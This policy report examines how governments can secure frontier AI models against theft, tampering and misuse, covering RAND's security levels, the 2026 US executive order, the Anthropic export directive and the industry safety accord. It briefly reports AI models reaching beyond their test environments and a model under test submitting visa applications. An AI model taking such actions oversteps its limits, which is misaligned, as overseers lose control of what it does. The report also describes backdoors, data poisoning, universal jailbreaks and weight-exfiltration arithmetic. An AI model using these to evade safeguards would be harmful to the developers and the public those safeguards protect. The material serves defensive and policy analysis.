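# Securing AI systems against malicious use: what governments can require or fund, and what earlier security rules achieved

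## What has to be secured, and against whom

AI security is the protection of artificial-intelligence systems against people who would steal them, tamper with them or use them to cause harm. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security, but a trained AI model is an unusual asset because it costs a great deal to produce and very little to use. It consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that a developer obtains by running enormous amounts of data through a training program. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model for roughly 750 words. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and gets the model without the filters, account checks and monitoring that the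 owner runs around the original.

Governments take an interest in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because they are dual-use. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them. The policy dispute is over how far governments should compel developers to secure these models, and how far persuasion or money would work as well.

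### Three routes to malicious use

An attacker can misuse somebody else's model by stealing its weights, tampering with the model or its training, or accessing it through an ordinary account. Each route needs different defences, so a rule that closes one may leave the others open.

Theft of model weights is hard to undo because the developer cannot update or recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recall, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. The safeguards resemble those of a bank or an intelligence agency: few copies, encryption, guarded buildings, background checks on the few people with access, and limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

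An attacker may change how a model behaves instead of stealing it. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers two forms of this tampering: backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves whoever planted the loyalty. An attacker with inside access may alter the training code or the weights. An attacker without it may plant documents where a developer will collect them as training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in October 2025, from joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that this kind of poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Developers can screen incoming data, require a second person's approval for changes to sensitive code, and compare running software with a trusted reference copy. Screening is the weak point, and the draft *SL5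 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires it while acknowledging that the best available methods are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

Attackers can abuse a model through ordinary access, without breaking in, by opening an account or buying time on someone else's and asking the model for help. Developers defend against this by training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, suspending accounts and restricting who may use the most capable systems. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Covino cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of restricted access, which limited the Mythos model so that defenders would benefit first. Refusals and filters are far from foolproof. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal "jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards for all kinds of request,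 against the best-defended systems it knew.

There is field evidence for this route too. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. It said the tools gave attackers no new capability, but let them exploit old weaknesses faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

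These routes sometimes overlap. In distillation, an attacker trains a copycat model on the original's answers. This looks like ordinary use but is close to theft, and RAND lists it among the ways to steal a model. Still, a safeguard against one route rarely protects against another. Limiting outgoing data doesn't keep a poisoned document from coming in, nor does guarding a data centre stop a paying customer from misusing the model. RAND left both tampering and the misuse of legitimate access outside its scope, so a legal duty to reach one of its security levels would by itself protect mainly against theft.

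### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national-security officials, and reviewed the public record of past intrusions. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Attackers may exploit flaws in software, steal or guess credentials, subvert the system that controls access, or find a way around it. They may also use weaknesses specific to AI systems, eavesdrop on networks, enter the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, extort or plant an employee. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against other kinds of targets. Many of the methods are separate ways to reach the same file, and RAND concluded that heavy spending against one group does not make up for a gap in another.

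RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the capabilities of the class below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes.

| Level | Attackers whom the system should stop | Some safeguards in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1): hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
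| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests, response staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3), including disgruntled employees and industrial spies | No direct read access to the weights even for authorised staff, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
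| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for the three least capable classes of attacker but feasible for the two most capable. A company that plans only against criminals may never have considered these eight vectors.

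The scale is fairly reliable at its lower levels, since the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

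RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker it should stop, then listed safeguards as a rough minimum. It explicitly said that the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislator who put "SL3" into a statute would have to decide whether the law required stopping that attacker, which is hard to confirm before a real attack, or adopting the listed safeguards, which an inspector can check but which may go out of date.

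### What others have built on the scale

The most direct successor is the work of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It aims to ensure that a company could have SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published the group's first draft standard in March 2026. They describe the top attacker as about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting, because nobody can add these quickly. They leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the state's help.

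In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force also plans to produce working prototypes and propose research partnerships with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and calls for a national effort to reach SL5. *AI Integrity* applies the scale to tampering, with "integrity protections" aimed at SL4 and SL5 attackers, and so begins to fill a gap in the RAND report.

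Much of the technical groundwork comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes NIST's requirements for contractors who hold sensitive government information. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems, so it sets out only what SL5 adds or changes. *AI Integrity* asks NIST to develop voluntary standards specifically for frontier developers with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models and drafts guidance.

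### A worked example: slowing the thief down

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in two bytes. Over a link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying the whole model takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. If hardware at the boundary caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. That cap still leaves room for ordinary answers, since 10 megabits per second is more than a million characters of plain text every second.

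The figure of 18.5 days overstates the protection, though. RAND warned that a thief can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 and still have a decent model, which cuts the transfer to 4.6 days. Part of a model may also be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the transfer to less than two days. A cap of this kind delays the theft, but the delay helps only if somebody notices the traffic.

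For staff who run their own code on machines with access to the weights, RAND suggested a far tighter limit: total output of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size in a year. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, extracting the 2-terabyte file would take about 570 years and the compressed copy more than 140, even if no one was monitoring the output. That limit suits a research machine but is too low for a public chatbot, for which RAND proposed an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output.

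RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to it. Thiergart and colleagues agreed with the first group and included a hardware cap on data transfers in their draft. Any larger transfer would have to be made on encrypted physical media, and they acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

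### What frontier models could do by December 2026

Much of the urgency comes from what AI models can now do to a computer network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). No model had completed an attack on a much smaller and weakly defended AISI network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so.

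Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also describes the test's limits: nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The lack of defenders matters because an alert security team might have cut the intrusion short. With the safeguards off, the result does not describe the public product, but anyone who stole the weights would have a model without safeguards.

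AISI tracks how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, and that by May newer models had exceeded the February projection too. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks in a 2026 AISI comparison. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes a changed "risk calculus for all organisations", and the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

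These results also raise doubts about RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by their people, money, skill and infrastructure. RAND cautioned in 2024 that its estimates of what each class could do might change substantially. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen especially the attackers with fewer resources. If a small criminal group can rent or steal skills that once required a large team, a company needs a higher level of protection against the same group. Rosen and Covino already consider most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers.

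### The instruments

Their memo reaches for several tools at once: technical standards for high-security data centres, voluntary commitments by AI companies, accredited outside auditors, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Governments have six main instruments to choose from, and can combine them:

- Voluntary code: published security practices that a company may follow or ignore without legal penalty.
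- Industry certification: an accredited outside body checks the company against an agreed standard, and customers can ask for the certificate.
- Contract condition: a public agency buys AI only from companies that accept its security terms.
- Statutory standard: a law imposes a security requirement, with penalties for breach.
- Approval before release: a company may not put a model on the market until a public authority has agreed.
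- Public funding: the state pays for security research, testing or secure facilities, or supplies help such as threat intelligence itself.

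## The case for voluntary cooperation, and the American scheme of 2026

A voluntary code is the least demanding of these instruments, and in 2026 the Trump administration made it the basis of federal policy on frontier AI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (June 2026) described a policy that relied on developers' cooperation instead of mandatory safety requirements and focused on cybersecurity and national security. That same month, the Commerce Department used a separate law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. The American case therefore helps show both what cooperation can achieve and whether it stays voluntary.

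### The argument for cooperation

Supporters of voluntary cooperation mainly fear that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, President Trump attributed that lead to the industry's talent and to his government's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". He repeated the point in September and described the race with China as one with no second place, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical-risk firm Stratfor, similarly warns that limits on releasing models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them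 abroad. Stratfor was writing about the Trump administration's own interventions, which had already moved well away from the approach Trump described.

Developers also know their systems better than an outside regulator does, because they have the training records and usage logs and employ the engineers who built the safeguards. The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026 follows this logic. It lets each company design its own controls and has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the government might go further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, through which companies would write and enforce their own safety and security rules.

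The speed of change is another argument for voluntary cooperation. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June. By 1 December its successors could break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which GPT-5.6 could not do. Rules written around the summer's models would have been out of date within about five months. This is a strong objection to prescriptive standards, which specify the safeguard to install, but a weaker one to laws that require a result and let the company choose the method.

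Advocates also expect a company to tell a partner more than it would tell an inspector. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that companies which join the federal scheme may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model). A company has reason to answer narrowly and through its lawyers if the questioner can impose fines, and less reason to do so if the questioner can only help. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the partner not becoming an inspector later.

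The companies had their own practical reasons to cooperate. In May, before the order existed, sources at top AI companies told Axios for *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that they were cooperating with the White House partly to get defensive tools to cyber defenders faster. According to the same report, the labs also saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

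### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The administration had considered a tougher scheme. In May, according to the Miami Herald, Politico reported on plans for a vetting system that might require companies to get a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. Trump then put off signing a milder draft. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reported fears that even a "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing, slow American development and let China take the lead. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, a change that Politico called a victory for the industry.

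The heart of the order is section 3, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to design a framework with developers. A model would pass through it as follows:

1. The developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it crosses the threshold, after consulting other officials.
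3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a covered frontier model. The term's meaning depends on the benchmark, which officials had yet to build and would then keep secret. Under a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the amount of computation used in training, a developer can work out for itself whether its model is covered, but under the order it has to ask. There is a reasonable case for the secrecy, since a public list of offensive cyber tests would help developers train models to pass them and might give attackers ideas. But it also prevents smaller companies and outside researchers from telling which models are covered.

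The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Just Security, a forum on national-security law, pointed out that the order doesn't give a purpose for the access period, though press coverage suggested that officials would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before a public release. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming late in the period.

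Section 2 offers help to those defending against these models. It gives the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those that people or models find, and decide which patches to release first. Coordination matters because AI models can find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, and several teams scanning the same program may overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. CISA must also make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But Trump provided no new money for this work, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds for the 2027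 financial year.

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting, under existing criminal laws, people who misuse AI to break into computers. The order does not require developers to protect their weights to any particular standard. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to work with industry on data centre security, again by offering help rather than imposing a duty on developers.

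The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This statement covers only the powers that section 3 might otherwise seem to create, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A developer could therefore cite the statement in a political argument but couldn't rely on it to stop the Commerce Department from using export law.

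### The earlier testing agreements

The government already had a voluntary way to examine new models. In 2024 NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (5 May 2026) reported that CAISI had added Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the two older deals to fit the administration's AI plan. CAISI was to evaluate models before deployment and research AI security.

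| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA design it; the NSA's director decides which models it covers |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Any developer that chooses to take part |
| Models | Major new models, under the 2024 agreements | Models above a secret threshold of cyber capability |
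| Timing | Before and after public release, under the 2024 agreements | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Public information | No provision for public transparency on tests in the 2024 agreements | Classified benchmark and thresholds |

The June order shifted the main role in the system from a civilian standards body to the intelligence and security agencies. It made NIST's director one of several officials to consult and doesn't name CAISI. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about the omission. The change brings in the NSA's expertise in offensive cyber operations, which is needed to test hacking ability. It also brings in the NSA's secrecy, although the older agreements weren't very open either.

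Both arrangements cover only the developers who take part, a weakness the Congressional Research Service identified in the order. A developer may decline, officials may set the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to uncover a danger. The service also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would itself attract attackers.

### The export letters of June

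Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much stronger measure. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes Fable as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting off both models for every customer, and it did so that night, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) in Fortune. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping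 US Order* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the national-security concern, so the main public evidence of the reason is Anthropic's account. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, but it had received only verbal evidence. The technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company acknowledged that nobody can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It had aimed to make them narrow or expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by every frontier company.

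Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders couldn't weigh the two sides. According to the statement, Anthropic had worked before the launch with the US government, the UK's institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. That work did not settle whether the company could sell the model, which damages the case for cooperation whoever was right about the jailbreak.

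The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, which explains how a trade rule applied inside Anthropic's own offices. Just Security considered the tool familiar but its breadth unprecedented, because the restriction applied to every foreign national in the world.

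The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a listed group, which Quartz (2026) put at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place against "diversion risks", the danger of a technology reaching the wrong people. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not explain what that meant. On 30 June, 18 days after the first directive, a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials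 had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it limited the release at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this sequence as the moment when government approval became a formal practice. "Formal" is too strong, because no published rule required OpenAI to wait, but in practice the company had asked for permission, waited and received it.

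### A finished framework that nobody could read

At this point the framework itself still didn't exist. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the government had not released the procedures, standards or definitions that would apply. The White House met its deadline of 1 August, Constantin (2026) reported two days later in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework document was not, but the White House would not publish it, list who had seen it or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

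Classification can explain why the benchmark is secret, but not why the public, or a fourth developer, may not read an unclassified description of the procedure. The three companies that saw the draft could prepare for it and perhaps shape it, which gave them an advantage over rivals that hadn't seen it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That last point would matter to Britain, whose institute tests American models.

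Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources present one critic's case. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and deeply distrusts Trump. Conner warns that a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or approve a favoured company's model and hold back its competitor's, but has no evidence that either has happened. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The article's main demand is that Congress pass a law allowing temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory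 disclosure and access to the courts.

The method drew criticism from several directions that summer. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had dismissed the risks earlier and hired none of the experts it needed. According to PYMNTS, he described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to Politico.

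### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration returned to relying on companies' promises, when Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should also assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement. The clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

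Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the measures. Under the accord's text, turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Alex Pascal, who directs a centre on internet and society, replied that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord also left gaps that matter for security. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but was not among the six signatories. The four layers concern what models can do and how they behave, but none sets a level of protection for the weights, so a company could keep every promise and still have weights that are easy to steal.

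On 4 October Trump announced a task force to run the policy, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named its leaders as director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. An incident at Anthropic soon prompted the force's first "action". A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. By 16 October the force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

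The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day work programme, due to end in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, called these extremely thorny questions for so short a period.

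On 3 December the force met the six companies and agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The White House published the commitments that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
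|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated plan for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

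The first deadline, 31 December, is for hiring an auditor, and there is none for finishing an audit. A company could meet it by signing a contract that day, before any auditing begins. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls should watch, and that the accord has no clear penalty for a missed deadline. The companies will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. That should mean the government need not talk to each of the six separately, though it also gives the companies a place to agree on a common position.

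### Did the voluntary scheme turn into compulsion?

The sequence suggests that when a government asks for cooperation without publishing the rules, its requests gradually become orders. The evidence partly supports this. Commerce certainly compelled Anthropic. OpenAI received only a request, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

Rough arithmetic shows how a government request can work like a requirement. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and approval for a broad launch, while the restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days. If a day of limited preview costs a company one unit and a day of shutdown costs three, because a shutdown also cuts off existing customers, then refusing the request saves 12 units but risks losing 54. The company does better to comply if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 22 per cent. The factor of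 three is invented, and a real company would also consider its reputation and its government contracts. Published rules would at least let the company estimate the chance of a shutdown, but in late June 2026 it had little to go on except what had happened to Anthropic.

The word "drift" fits less well. Commerce acted seven weeks before the framework was due, probably under a law from 2018, so the ban cannot have grown out of the framework. After June the policy also moved in the other direction, towards an accord without penalties. The commitments became more specific in December but gained no legal force. Anthropic is also an awkward test case because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic specifically. If so, the episode is better evidence about that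 dispute than about voluntary schemes.

Publishing the framework would not have prevented the ban either. The export statute was public all along, and it allows private letters. On 12 June, Anthropic lacked a statement of reasons, a standard it could meet and a quick way to contest the decision. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases if it comes from a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Just Security concluded that unless officials are willing to consider broader safety rules, they may have no option except one-off private directives. On this reading, the trouble came from a gap in the law. Officials believed that they had found a dangerous model but had no procedure for pausing one, so they used a trade power made for other purposes.

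The administration would dispute that account. The order's text rules out licensing under the framework, and HSF Kramer notes the repeated emphasis on voluntary participation. In his letters, Lutnick describes the export controls as a temporary national-security measure. The department narrowed them after two weeks and withdrew them after 18 days, once it was satisfied about diversion. This defense has some weight, since a permanent licensing regime would not normally release a product so quickly. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited for clearance for GPT-5.6, which was under no export restriction. It also gives other developers no way to predict the next intervention.

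A stricter test would come if a developer refused to submit a covered model or had no auditor by January. If the government only complained, that would show the scheme was voluntary. If it sent an export letter, Conner's description would be hard to dispute.

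## The case for security standards set by statute

Under the September accord, a developer that refuses to hire an auditor breaks no law. Supporters of a statutory standard want refusal to carry a penalty known in advance, and they want the law to cover companies that never signed anything. The most detailed plan comes from RAND. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines American security rules for other industries and sketches how a similar law could work for AI.

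### Why persuasion may fall short

A developer whose weights are stolen loses an expensive asset, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Mitch and colleagues therefore doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to spend enough on protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who steal weights would also face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that encourage the original developer to deploy its model safely.

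Competition makes the problem worse. Developers in a race may see security as something that slows them down, and they have even less reason to accept the delay if they think their rivals won't. A legal minimum helps because it requires every domestic rival to meet the same standard, though it doesn't bind rivals in China, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge.

Voluntary practice is also uneven. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six different sets of standards and guidance. They also cite Meta's then chief AI scientist, who called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". A voluntary code is unlikely to change much at a company whose leaders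 dismiss the danger.

*AI Integrity* instead favors voluntary standards over mandatory audits, because companies could then choose protections that suit their own risk profile. Government buyers could still use the standards as a benchmark. But a company's own risk profile leaves out most of the harm to strangers, which is the harm a statute is supposed to address.

How much that matters depends on how dangerous a stolen model would be, and there is little evidence on this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though the report mentions leaks separately. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little record of security lapses at private AI companies causing serious harm to society, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power. Open-weight models also limit the benefit of a law. If they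 stay only about six months behind closed models on cyber tasks, protecting a closed model's weights keeps its hacking capabilities from attackers for at most about six months.

### Who wants a statute

Supporters of statutory security standards include Anthropic, a company that the law would bind. Its framework for legislators, published in June, asks governments to require a security programme that covers model weights, the machines that train and run models, partners' access and internal development (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would run regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, and would tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and how far they had fixed them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced state actors among the likely attackers.

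The proposal is less strict than it sounds, because it sets no level of protection and calls only for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise". It would impose civil penalties for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents, but not for weak security. Anthropic may also gain commercially from a law that makes its rivals take on costs it already has.

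*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further on enforcement. It proposes that the government set binding minimum standards and send in its own examiners, as the Federal Reserve does in its permanent supervision of the largest banks. ARI objects that developers can revise their commitments at will under self-regulation, so its plan would not let the safety margin fall below the level of the previous review. However, the blueprint covers safety in general, and the theft of model weights is not one of its five risk areas.

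The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder start, in which companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their weights and training runs. The duties would become stricter and more exact as models grew more capable. Phasing them in is more practical because, according to the same paper, no company at the time met SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

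### How to word a requirement

A law to protect an AI model's weights can require either a specific safeguard or a result. A prescriptive standard requires the safeguard, such as a limit of 10 megabits per second on outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. An inspector can check the limit by looking at the hardware, and every company knows what to buy. But the limit protects less as thieves get better at compressing models, and a company can meet it while neglecting the rest of its security. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under such rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise.

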